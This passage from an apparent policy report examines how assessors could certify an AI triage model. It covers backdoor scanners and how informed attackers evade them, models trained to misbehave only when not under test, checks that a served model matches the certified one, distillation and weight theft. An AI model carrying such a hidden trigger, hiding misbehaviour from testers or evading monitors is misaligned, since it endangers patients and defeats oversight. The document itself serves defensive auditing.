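Both methods suit a backdoor that links a fixed phrase to a predictable response. But a trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, which users can express in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to people who write obsessively about Harry Potter. In an experiment to see whether such a trigger would leak, the model generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an innocent question about a book title that would not have set it off.

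The experiment tested only the leaking stage and used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so it does not give a detection rate for the scanner. But if the trigger never leaks, the later stages have nothing to rank. An attacker targeting a triage model could use notes about elderly patients who live alone as the trigger. No phrase would recur in the leaked text, so the assessor would do better to compare the triage categories the model assigns to pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's circumstances. That works only if the assessor thinks to test those circumstances.

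Attackers can also study a scanner and adapt. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method for recovering one word or word fragment of the trigger from the fine-tuned weights, without running the model. Khilar fixed the rule before testing it on newly designed triggers. But the method recovered none of 16 triggers when an attacker who knew about it trained the models to evade it. Khilar confirmed that the backdoor still worked every time in eight of those models. A public scanner therefore gives less protection against a well-informed supplier than its first results suggest.

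Developers can also overestimate a scanner by testing it on the models they used to build it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner whose developers started with three backdoored models and five clean ones. The paper reports false alarms from harmless text, including a tutorial on a common way of encoding data. The developers could change the scanner's rules to avoid those alarms, but they warn that a scanner with fewer false alarms may also find fewer unknown backdoors. NIST guards against overestimates by withholding the test models, which is one reason to give the TrojAI scores more weight than most.

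Another kind of detector monitors the model's internal activity while it runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers of this kind have detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. They might not work on a different family of models, or on a model that an attacker has trained to evade them. They also work only when the trigger is present, so they are more useful to a hospital that monitors the model in use than to an assessor who does not know the trigger.

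| Method | What it looks for | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best TrojAI detectors for language models | With BAIT, an answer that stays almost certain whatever the prompt | About 7 billion weights | AUC of 1.00, but close to guessing in the worst case on unreliable triggers | Rate not given; a persistent problem across the programme | Unreliable triggers, larger models |
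| Microsoft's scanner, fixed answer | Leaked training examples and changes in attention and output | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Triggers that vary or depend on meaning |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | The same, plus a rise in vulnerabilities | About 4 and 8 billion weights | 5 of 6 | Rate not given for this task | Triggers that vary or depend on meaning |
| Reading the trigger from fine-tuned weights | Traces of the trigger's own words | Fine-tuned language models | 0 of 16 when the attacker knew the method | Rate not given | Attackers who adapt |

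None of the language-model results covers poison planted in a supplier's web text. The TrojAI organisers inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning, because training even the smaller language models from scratch cost too much. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used fine-tuning. The triage provider may well use a model with 8 billion weights, which is within the tested range. If a clerk had altered its hospital records, the published results would be a rough guide to the chance of finding a fixed phrase. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of finding a backdoor planted by the 250 documents that could have poisoned the supplier's model before the provider bought it.

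### Other limits of testing before release

An assessor can miss a planted behaviour by testing a model under conditions that differ from its use. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor that activates only when one trigger appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. If each hospital puts its own name in the system prompt, an attacker could use one hospital's name as the first trigger and a drug's name as the second. An assessor who used a system prompt that named no hospital could test every drug without activating the backdoor. Testing each hospital's configuration separately would address this, but it would multiply the work by the number of hospitals.

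Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained dozens of models to misbehave only when a marker in the prompt suggested real use.

The surrounding system changes as well. A hospital may let the software read referral letters that nurses used to summarise by hand, which gives outsiders a new way to supply a trigger even though the model's weights have not changed since the test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

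Assessors also have little time, and some scans are slow. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT with a limit of 24 hours per model, and it did not finish on the smallest models, which had 270 million weights. Its running time depends on vocabulary size, which can be very large even in a small model. An assessor who has to scan 20 hospital configurations in a fortnight must choose methods partly for their speed. The certificate should name any scan that did not finish.

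### Trials that would settle the question

Banerjee and Aarne consider both black-box and white-box auditing significantly underdeveloped. To claim more for their searches, assessors need published detection and false-alarm rates from blind trials on models as large as those companies deploy.

These would resemble the trials with planted records, but would use whole models instead of datasets. TrojAI provides a template. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a procedure flags fewer than 1 per cent of clean models, the organiser would need to test about 300 clean models and get no false alarms. Training 300 large models from scratch would cost far too much, but fine-tuning copies of a few dozen existing ones is affordable. The copies would have to differ in their data and training settings, because testing 300 near-identical models would be equivalent to testing far fewer independent ones.

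The test models should include backdoors triggered by fixed phrases, by meaning, and by pairs of triggers, as well as backdoors that work only some of the time. A separate team should plant some of the backdoors after studying the scanners. At least a few should be planted during pre-training, where evidence is scarcest and each model costs the most. The organiser should publish a detection rate for each kind, since an average of 80 per cent could hide a complete failure on triggers defined by meaning.

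For the largest models, the trial would need the developers' co-operation, because only they hold the weights. A developer could run the scanners on its own servers, while the organiser chose which copies to poison without telling the developer's staff or the assessors.

With such results, the triage certificate could report how well the search works, instead of only "we searched for triggers and found none." With invented numbers, it might read, "In blind trials on models of this size, our procedure found 57 of 60 fixed-phrase backdoors and flagged 2 of 300 clean models. It found 9 of 60 triggers defined by meaning." A hospital would then know that the procedure misses most triggers defined by meaning, so it should keep checking the model's decisions about particular groups of patients.

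## Is the model in use the one that was assessed?

A clean scan or a good test score applies only to the file of weights that was assessed. The hospital also needs to know that the same file produces the categories on its nurses' screens. An assessor who can read the files on the server can check most of this in seconds. If the provider runs the model on its own machines, the assessor can usually examine only the model's answers, and can detect a crude substitution from them much more readily than a subtle one. If the provider publishes the weights, anyone can make altered versions that the assessor has never seen.

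### When the assessor can read the files

Suppose the triage model has 8 billion weights, each stored in two bytes. A machine that hashes a gigabyte per second can hash the whole file in 16 seconds. If the result matches the hash on the certificate, the hospital has exactly the weights that were certified. No statistical test can establish this as firmly.

But a patient's category depends on the system prompt as well as the weights, and on any filters that shorten the note or override the answer. The software may also add relevant passages to each note from a collection of documents, called a retrieval source. If that collection includes the hospital's guidelines and someone rewrites the page on chest pain, patients with chest pain may get different categories from the same weights. The certificate should therefore list a separate hash for the weights, the system prompt, the filter rules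 and the software that runs the model, and record settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

A fixed hash does not suit the guidelines because the hospital has to correct them, and each correction would void the certificate. The assessor could instead certify who may edit them and require the hospital to rerun a set of test notes after each edit.

A mismatch can also be innocent. To fit the model on a cheaper graphics card, the hospital's IT department might store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 (quantisation). The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, but its hash is completely different and nobody has assessed it. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash too. The provider can prevent most of these false alarms by having every version it distributes assessed.

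Finally, a server can store the certified file in one folder and load its model from another. To confirm which file the server loaded, the assessor has to watch the software start or rely on hardware that signs a record of the files loaded.

### When the assessor sees only answers

An assessor without access to the server could send the same prompts to the provider's interface and to a trusted copy of the certified model, then compare the answers. But one model can give different answers to the same prompt. Most language models choose words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, rounding can make the result of a sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, and graphics processors change that order with the workload. A tiny difference can change one word and then the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000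 identical requests to one model, without random word choice, produced 80 different answers. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared commercial services with their own copies of the same models on 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore turned the comparison into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the interface and the reference model give every possible answer to every prompt with the same probability. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If *A* is the average number of matches, the test computes

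*D* = *A*(reference, reference) + *A*(interface, interface) − 2*A*(reference, interface).

If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and *D* is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions out of 50 on average, but two answers from different sources match at 9. Then *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor calculates *D* many times for pairs of samples that both come from the reference model. If fewer than 5 per cent of those values are as large as 6, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that both sources run the same model.

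With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 per cent. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failed test does not show why the answers differ, and an honest company may have set up the software badly. Still, some interfaces' answers differed from those of Meta's weights as much as an entirely different model's would have.

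Cai and colleagues later found that when a quantised version supplied only 20 per cent of the answers, the test detected it no more often than it raised false alarms. Other text-only checks did no better against quantisation. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Asking the model what it is reveals at most its model family, and a system prompt can make it claim to be a different model.

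In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One Google model answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface, but only about 37 per cent through each of the resellers. Of the 24 interfaces they examined, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers to chosen questions. Zhang and colleagues caution that fingerprints are probabilistic and that an interface that passes one month may serve a different model the next.

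The most recent test, from *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, makes more allowance for differences between honest providers. Providers choose their own temperatures, word penalties and default system prompts, which can make a whole batch of answers more or less probable under the claimed model. A substitute model, by contrast, produces individual answers that remain improbable after the auditor has adjusted for the batch. The auditor fits one temperature to all the answers, counts the remaining outliers, and compares the count with the highest that honest providers' settings normally produce.

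Across 26 apparently honest interfaces, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected substitution of one answer in ten with at least 69 per cent power in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. An adapted version of the 2024 test had no power in the conditions where the two were compared. But the new test was less reliable when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. When this model supplied one answer in ten, 400 requests gave 71 per cent power with fixed settings and short answers, but none with the default settings that an ordinary user gets. This weakness is a problem for certification because the model most likely to be running without approval is an earlier or later version of the approved one.

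Triage software is harder to identify from its outputs than a chatbot because it returns a category instead of a paragraph, which gives the assessor less to compare. If an altered model disagreed with the certified one on 2 per cent of notes, the assessor would need to test about 150 notes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any disagreement. The assessor would then have to rule out rounding as the cause. If the model had been altered to misjudge only notes that contain a trigger, it would match the certified model on all the others, so testing those notes would not reveal the change.

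### What the provider can reveal to strengthen the check

Much of the uncertainty disappears if the provider shares the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, the verifier feeds the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the model gives every possible token *i* a score ℓ(*i*), and the sampler adds noise *g*(*i*) from the seed, multiplied by the temperature *T*. The token with the highest total should be the next word. If the verifier expects token *v* and the provider returned token *c*, the discrepancy is

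δ = [ℓ(*v*) + *T* · *g*(*v*)] − [ℓ(*c*) + *T* · *g*(*c*)].

When the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding can change which token is chosen when two score almost equally, which produces a small δ, whereas a different model produces large δ values more often. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit quantised model from the original almost perfectly.

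To decide how much discrepancy to tolerate, the verifier runs the correct model on several kinds of graphics processor and measures how much the results vary. This requires judging what counts as the same model. For one of the three models tested, a different but legitimate software package caused discrepancies about as large as storing some of the model's working memory at lower precision, which the researchers wanted to detect. They left that package out of the main baseline. An assessor who included it would have missed some real changes, but excluding it could lead to accusing a hospital that used the package in good faith.

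Token-DiFR needs the weights, so an outside assessor can use it only if the provider publishes or shares them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for providers that keep their weights secret. The provider publishes a hash of its model and returns, with every answer, a commitment to the scores used to generate it. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary user and reveals itself only after receiving an answer. It then demands a proof that the committed scores are close to those of the model with the published hash. For certification, that hash would have to match the one on the certificate.

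In experiments, a single audited request exposed a smaller substitute model at least 40 per cent of the time, and a model run at reduced precision at least 1.3 per cent of the time. If a share α of requests goes to the wrong model and each audit of such a request succeeds with probability *d*, the auditor needs about

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α*d*)

audits for a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider. With one request in ten going to a smaller model, that is 74 audits. Guo and colleagues report that their method slows the service by no more than about 1 per cent, though each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the answer it checks.

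These numbers apply to a provider that cheats to save money, and Guo and colleagues assume such a provider will cheat on at least a tenth of requests. Someone who wants to harm one clinic's patients might divert only one request in 10,000, and the auditor would then need about 75,000 audits. Sending the audit notes under that clinic's name would help, but only if the auditor suspected the right clinic.

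Other schemes reduce the work by proving less. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider commit to features of the model's internal activity before it sees the auditor's query, which adds at most 2.1 per cent to the work when the provider handles 32 requests together. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a proof in 98.6 milliseconds, compared with 803 seconds for an earlier cryptographic system, but acknowledges that it does not prove the whole calculation correct. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which scales partial proofs to a model with 70 billion weights, warns that a committed record can contain false calculations outside the part the verifier checks.

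Trusted hardware remains the simplest option for the triage provider. Cai and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion weights in a protected enclave, and its throughput fell by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once.

| Check | What the provider must reveal | What the assessor must have | How it allows for honest variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers only | Sample answers from the certified model | Compares distributions of answers, at both accepted precisions |
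| *API-TAIL* | Answers only | The weights | Adjusts for the batch, then counts outliers |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR | Answers, random seed and sampling method | The weights | Measures discrepancies on several machines |
| Guo and colleagues | A hash of the model, commitments to scores, and proofs on request | An account that looks like any other user's | Accepts small distances from a high-precision calculation |
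| Trusted hardware | A signed record of the software and weights loaded | The expected hashes | Does not depend on comparing answers |

### When anyone can alter the weights

When a provider publishes a model's weights, checking the model's identity is easy because anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash. But they can also train the model further, which can weaken its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Developers have tried to build safeguards that withstand further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined several of these methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat protections that had looked durable in the original tests.

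Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a dataset and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. The filtering did no visible damage to unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

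This is good evidence for filtering training data as a safeguard, but it does not apply to triage software. Filtering can keep a model from learning a specialised subject, but triage software has to recognise heart attacks, and no omission from its training data would stop someone from training it to rank them lower.

A certificate for a published model can therefore cover only the file with the stated hash, not models made from it. The assessor's test results describe the original, and even a little training can change behaviour well outside the subject of that training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code for only 42 steps, and their test could detect the change more than half the time from how the model continued encyclopaedia articles. The assessor also cannot know how many altered versions exist. If three hospitals each adapt the triage model to their own patients,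 all three adapted models are unassessed, even if accurate records trace each one back to the certified file.

### When a change needs a new assessment

European law allows a model to change after it has been assessed. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that has already been assessed needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

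Extending the triage model from emergency departments to a telephone helpline would change its purpose. Replacing the supplier's language model would very probably affect compliance, since accuracy and resistance to attack both depend on it. Correcting a spelling mistake on the nurse's screen would do neither. Rewriting the system prompt might or might not have one of these effects, so there is good reason to rerun the tests before deciding whether it does.

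Under the Act's own procedure for notified bodies, the provider must report any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or approve the change in a supplement to the certificate. Medical-device law, which governs the triage model's procedure, has a broadly similar rule for changes that could affect safety or performance. Providers that assess themselves, including most providers of Annex III systems, decide for themselves whether a change is substantial.

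The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. Whether a model that the provider retrains in-house each month "continues to learn" in this sense is not entirely clear. But the definition of a substantial modification suggests that this retraining could also be exempt, because it excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment.

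Suppose the triage provider retrains every month on new records from the same hospitals. Over five years it would release 60 versions, and a notified body could not fully assess each one. The notified body could instead approve a plan at the start that names the hospitals, fixes the training procedure, and forbids any release that fails a set of tests. Most of the files covered by the certificate would then not have existed when the assessor signed it. A hospital could no longer compare its file with a single hash, so the provider would have to publish a signed list of the versions it released under the plan, with the test results for each.

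If such a plan lets each monthly version be 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the previous one, accuracy can fall by 1.2 points in a year without breaking the rule, so the provider should compare every version with the one originally assessed. The provider also needs new test cases each month, because if a model is gradually adapted to the same 3,000 cases, its score on them will overstate its accuracy.

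Planned updates also give an attacker an opportunity. A clerk who wants to poison the model can wait until the assessor has left and alter records in the next month's batch. The provider would be following its approved plan, and the new version would count as a foreseen change. An assessor who approves a plan for monthly retraining should require the provider to check every batch against the hospitals' edit histories as carefully as it checked the original archive.

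### Checks run by someone other than the provider

If a provider itself reports which model is in use, the hospital depends on that provider to admit its own mistakes. Even an honest provider can miss a fault. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that substantially degraded its models' answers and went undetected for weeks. An independent monitor could run the continuous checks that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, and this would be quite cheap for triage software.

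For a model on the hospital's own server, the monitor's program would hash the weights, prompts, filters and software at every start and compare the hashes with a list held by the notified body. For a model in the provider's cloud, the monitor would not need a copy of the weights. During the assessment, the assessor could record the certified model's answers to a large stock of secret notes. The monitor would later send some of these notes every day through ordinary hospital accounts, using each only once and mixing them with real traffic so that the provider could not single them out.

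Suppose the monitor sends 500 notes a day. Because of rounding, the certified model's answers differ from its recorded ones on 0.2 per cent of notes, or one a day on average. An unapproved version's answers differ on 2 per cent, or ten a day. If the monitor raises an alarm at five differences in a day, it will catch a complete replacement on the first day about 97 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm a little more than once a year. If only one request in ten goes to the unapproved version, a single day's results will rarely reveal it. Over 30 days, though, there would be about 57 differences on average instead of 30, which would be very hard to attribute to chance.

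The assessor would have to record new answers for each approved version, so a provider that updates monthly would need 12 sets a year, or about 180,000 notes. At one note per second, a single machine could process them in roughly two days. The hospitals or their insurer should pay the monitor, and the contract should let the monitor report a mismatch to the notified body before telling the provider.

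## What can be checked about extraction and theft?

Someone can copy a model by calculating some of its weights from its answers, by training an imitation on those answers, or by taking the file itself. An assessor can check the defences against all three, but cannot certify that nobody copied the model before the audit. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a monitor can confirm that the certified model is running and still miss a second copy elsewhere.

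### Calculating weights from answers

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models using only queries. This layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers, where *h* is the model's width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is much larger than *h*, after about *h* sets of scores, each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens reveals *h*, and the scores themselves reveal the layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

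The queries cost $4 for the smaller model, ada, and $12 for the larger, babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. The last layer is a small part of a language model. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has 131 million weights, just under 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one.

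OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack relied on a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely, and it cost a tenth as much when the interface also returned log-probabilities. If a provider only forbade using the two together, the attack on babbage would cost about $120 instead of $12, which would deter few attackers. Copying babbage's layer took up to 40 million queries, which leaves a trace, but an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

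An assessor can test this defence in minutes by sending requests that use the two features and checking whether the interface rejects them. The provider can still give auditors log-probabilities through a separate account. The triage software returns only a category, so this attack would not work through its ordinary interface.

### Training an imitation

Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, but competitors can distill them too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own claims, and it uses them to argue for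 export controls on chips, which it already supported.

If the figures are right, each account averaged about 690 exchanges, so per-account limits might have caught very little. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. In one campaign, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's queries with those of unrelated customers.

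The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later made broader accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

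Imitating a model through distillation yields less than copying it. Reuters found that distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise describes the benefits as very uneven. They can be large for a skill that the copier has no way to train independently, but most distillation only helps to process and refine existing data.

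Buying a model's answers to train an imitation can be cheap. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens, at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $195,000. The copier must also pay to train the imitation, but for comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

An imitation of the triage model would need far fewer answers. An emergency department with 80,000 patients a year receives that many triage categories from the software, more than the 50,000 records in the provider's training archive. The hospital could train an imitation on its own logs without sending any unusual queries, or sell the logs to someone else to do so. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations as harder to stop than direct querying. The provider's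 contract can forbid the sale of logs, and an assessor can read the contract, but query monitoring can't detect a sale.

### Defences that change the answers

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company measured this in reasoning tokens, the text in which Claude works through a problem, and claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the evidence comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold.

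Even a 99 per cent reduction can leave a useful amount of data. One per cent of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges is 130,000, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's whole campaign. The comparison is rough because exchanges are not reasoning tokens, but it shows why an assessor should check how much data still gets out as well as the percentage reduction.

Some of the new controls are easy to test. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic no longer lets new accounts edit the messages around a block of the model's reasoning, because it says such edits are a common distillation technique. An assessor could open a new account and attempt one. For query monitoring, the assessor could check which patterns raise an alarm, who receives it, and how long it took to respond to past alarms.

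Other defences can undermine a certificate. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that US agencies recommend that providers limit the depth of reasoning in answers to suspected distillers or send their requests to weaker models, without telling them. One warning sign is continuous use at all hours without normal human variation. A crude check for this might flag an emergency department, which never closes. If the provider then sent the department's requests to a weaker model, nurses would receive triage categories from an uncertified model.

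The provider of a certified medical product should therefore block suspicious accounts openly and never secretly degrade their answers. Auditors, like attackers, send large numbers of systematic queries, and secretly rerouting those queries would spoil the audit. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of requests would stop 80 notes a year in that emergency department, so the nurses would need a way to triage those patients without the software.

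### Taking the file

Weight theft gives the thief the exact model. The research organisation RAND (2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing staff and breaking into a building, and found real-world examples of the vast majority. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The thief can then run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and pays only for the computing power.

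RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a defence should be able to stop. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, summarises level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 as protection for a company that is a priority target of a nation-state. Each level has a list of security measures, and RAND assigned each measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it prevents.

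For the triage provider, level 3 is a sensible goal because an engineer with access to the weights is a more likely thief than a foreign intelligence service. An assessor could verify that the measures listed for that level are in place. But the lists depend on the judgement of experts (RAND interviewed 32), who disagreed more about the abilities of sophisticated attackers than about those of amateurs. Meeting level 3 therefore shows that the provider has taken the measures RAND recommended, but not that they would stop a crime syndicate.

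Later work addresses level 5, the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins with requirements that companies must plan for years ahead, such as those for buildings and hardware, and builds on NIST SP 800-53, an established catalogue of security controls. An essay published by IFP proposes a national effort to reach level 5 in the United States. While a company is still building a level 5 facility, an assessor can check the plans and the construction work, but not the finished defence.

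RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind a model, with 44 attack methods and five levels of its own. This know-how is harder to protect because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. A certificate for the security of the weights should not imply that the provider's training methods are also protected from competitors.

Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, provide evidence that a checklist cannot. The assessor should check who chose the targets, whether the testers could try to bribe or deceive staff, and whether the provider fixed what they found. If four testers fail to reach the model's weights in two weeks, a similar team would probably struggle too, but the result is little evidence about an attacker who can spend a year trying.

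### How long a large file takes to leave

A limit on outgoing data is one of the few defences whose effect an assessor can calculate. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the network lets out at most *r* bytes a day, a thief needs at least *S*/*r* days to send them out. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, sending out one terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days, during which the provider could detect the theft.

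The calculation is less reassuring for small models. A thief can also quantise the weights to 4 bits each before sending them, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size.

| Weights | Size | Daily limit | Days to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 16 bits per weight | 1 terabyte | 1 gigabyte | 1,000 |
| The same model, 4 bits per weight | 250 gigabytes | 1 gigabyte | 250 |
| Triage model, 16 bits per weight | 16 gigabytes | 1 gigabyte | 16 |
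| Triage model, 4 bits per weight | 4 gigabytes | 1 gigabyte | 4 |
| Triage model, 4 bits per weight | 4 gigabytes | 25 megabytes | 160 |

The last row is realistic because triage answers are short. If the provider serves 100 emergency departments that each see 80,000 patients a year, it sends about 22,000 answers a day, or 22 megabytes at one kilobyte each. A chatbot company could not set such a tight limit on all its traffic, but it could set one on the machines that store the weights.

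An assessor can test the limit by trying to send out a large dummy file by every available route and checking whether each transfer stops and triggers an alarm. The assessor must also confirm that the limit covers the combined traffic of all servers, because ten servers with separate limits of one gigabyte a day could send out the terabyte in 100 days. The assessor should also find out who can raise the limit and whether doing so requires a second person's approval.

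A network limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk. It also doesn't protect weights stored in backups or on staff laptops, and *Security* says that some AI developers still store weights on researchers' laptops. If the triage provider installs its model on servers at 100 hospitals, each hospital has a complete copy, and the security of the weakest one determines how hard the model is to steal.

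### Why nobody can rule out an earlier copy

Even if an assessor finds every control in good order, someone could have copied the weights months earlier. Copying them would not change the original's hash, and the thief might have deleted the relevant log entries or used a machine that kept none. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

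An outbound limit allows a narrower claim about the past. If the provider enforced the one-gigabyte daily limit from the day it finished training the one-terabyte model, no more than 200 gigabytes can have left through that network by the time of an audit 200 days later. That is less than the whole file, even at 4 bits per weight. To show that the limit held throughout, the assessor would need records that nobody could have altered, and the claim would not cover disks or backups. For most models, an assessor can certify only that they found no sign of theft in certain logs between certain dates.

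### Recognising a suspected copy

If a rival releases a suspiciously similar triage product, the provider may want an assessor to determine whether it is a copy. A matching hash would prove that it is, but changing even one weight changes the file's hash. If the hashes differ, the assessor has to look for similarities that survive such changes.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers. For example, a provider can secretly divide the vocabulary in half and make the model slightly prefer one half. In a text of *T* tokens from an unrelated model, about *T*/2 should come from the preferred half. If the assessor counts *g* of them, the test statistic is

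*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2).

A model trained on watermarked answers may pick up a weak form of the preference. If it chose the preferred half 51 per cent of the time, *z* would reach 4 after about 40,000 tokens. An unrelated model would score that high about three times in 100,000, if its token choices were independent and it had no natural preference for that half. Further training on other text could weaken the pattern, so the assessor would need more tokens. Such a watermark is unsuitable for triage software because the software returns only a category, and changing some categories to leave a pattern would harm patients.

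A planted fingerprint is a secret prompt to which the provider has trained the model to give an unlikely answer. Suppose there are 20 such prompts, and an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching each answer. If further training erased 15 of the 20 from a stolen model, it would still match five. The chance of an unrelated model matching five or more is less than one in ten billion, assuming the matches are independent, so five matches would be strong evidence that the suspect model started from the provider's weights. A model trained to imitate the original's answers to ordinary prompts would probably not reproduce the fingerprint, because the copier would never have sent the secret prompts.

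Planted fingerprints are also backdoors, although harmless ones. If a provider wants a certificate that the assessor found no planted behaviour, it would have to disclose its fingerprints to the assessor, who would need to keep them secret.

An assessor who has the weights of both models can test directly whether one was derived from the other. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two unrelated sets of random numbers would typically have a correlation of about 0.0002, while a lightly fine-tuned copy would have a correlation close to 1 with its source. Real models share some structure, so the assessor should establish the normal range using models known to be unrelated. A thief can reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, so the test has to undo any reordering before comparing the weights.

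A rival of the triage provider may have licensed the same supplier's language model, in which case the two products' weights will be nearly identical even if the rival stole nothing. The assessor should subtract the supplier's weights from both and compare the remaining differences, which come from each company's own fine-tuning.

Tests designed to detect tampering, such as the one by Gao and colleagues, are poorly suited to identifying stolen copies of a model because they would often report a lightly altered copy as a different model.

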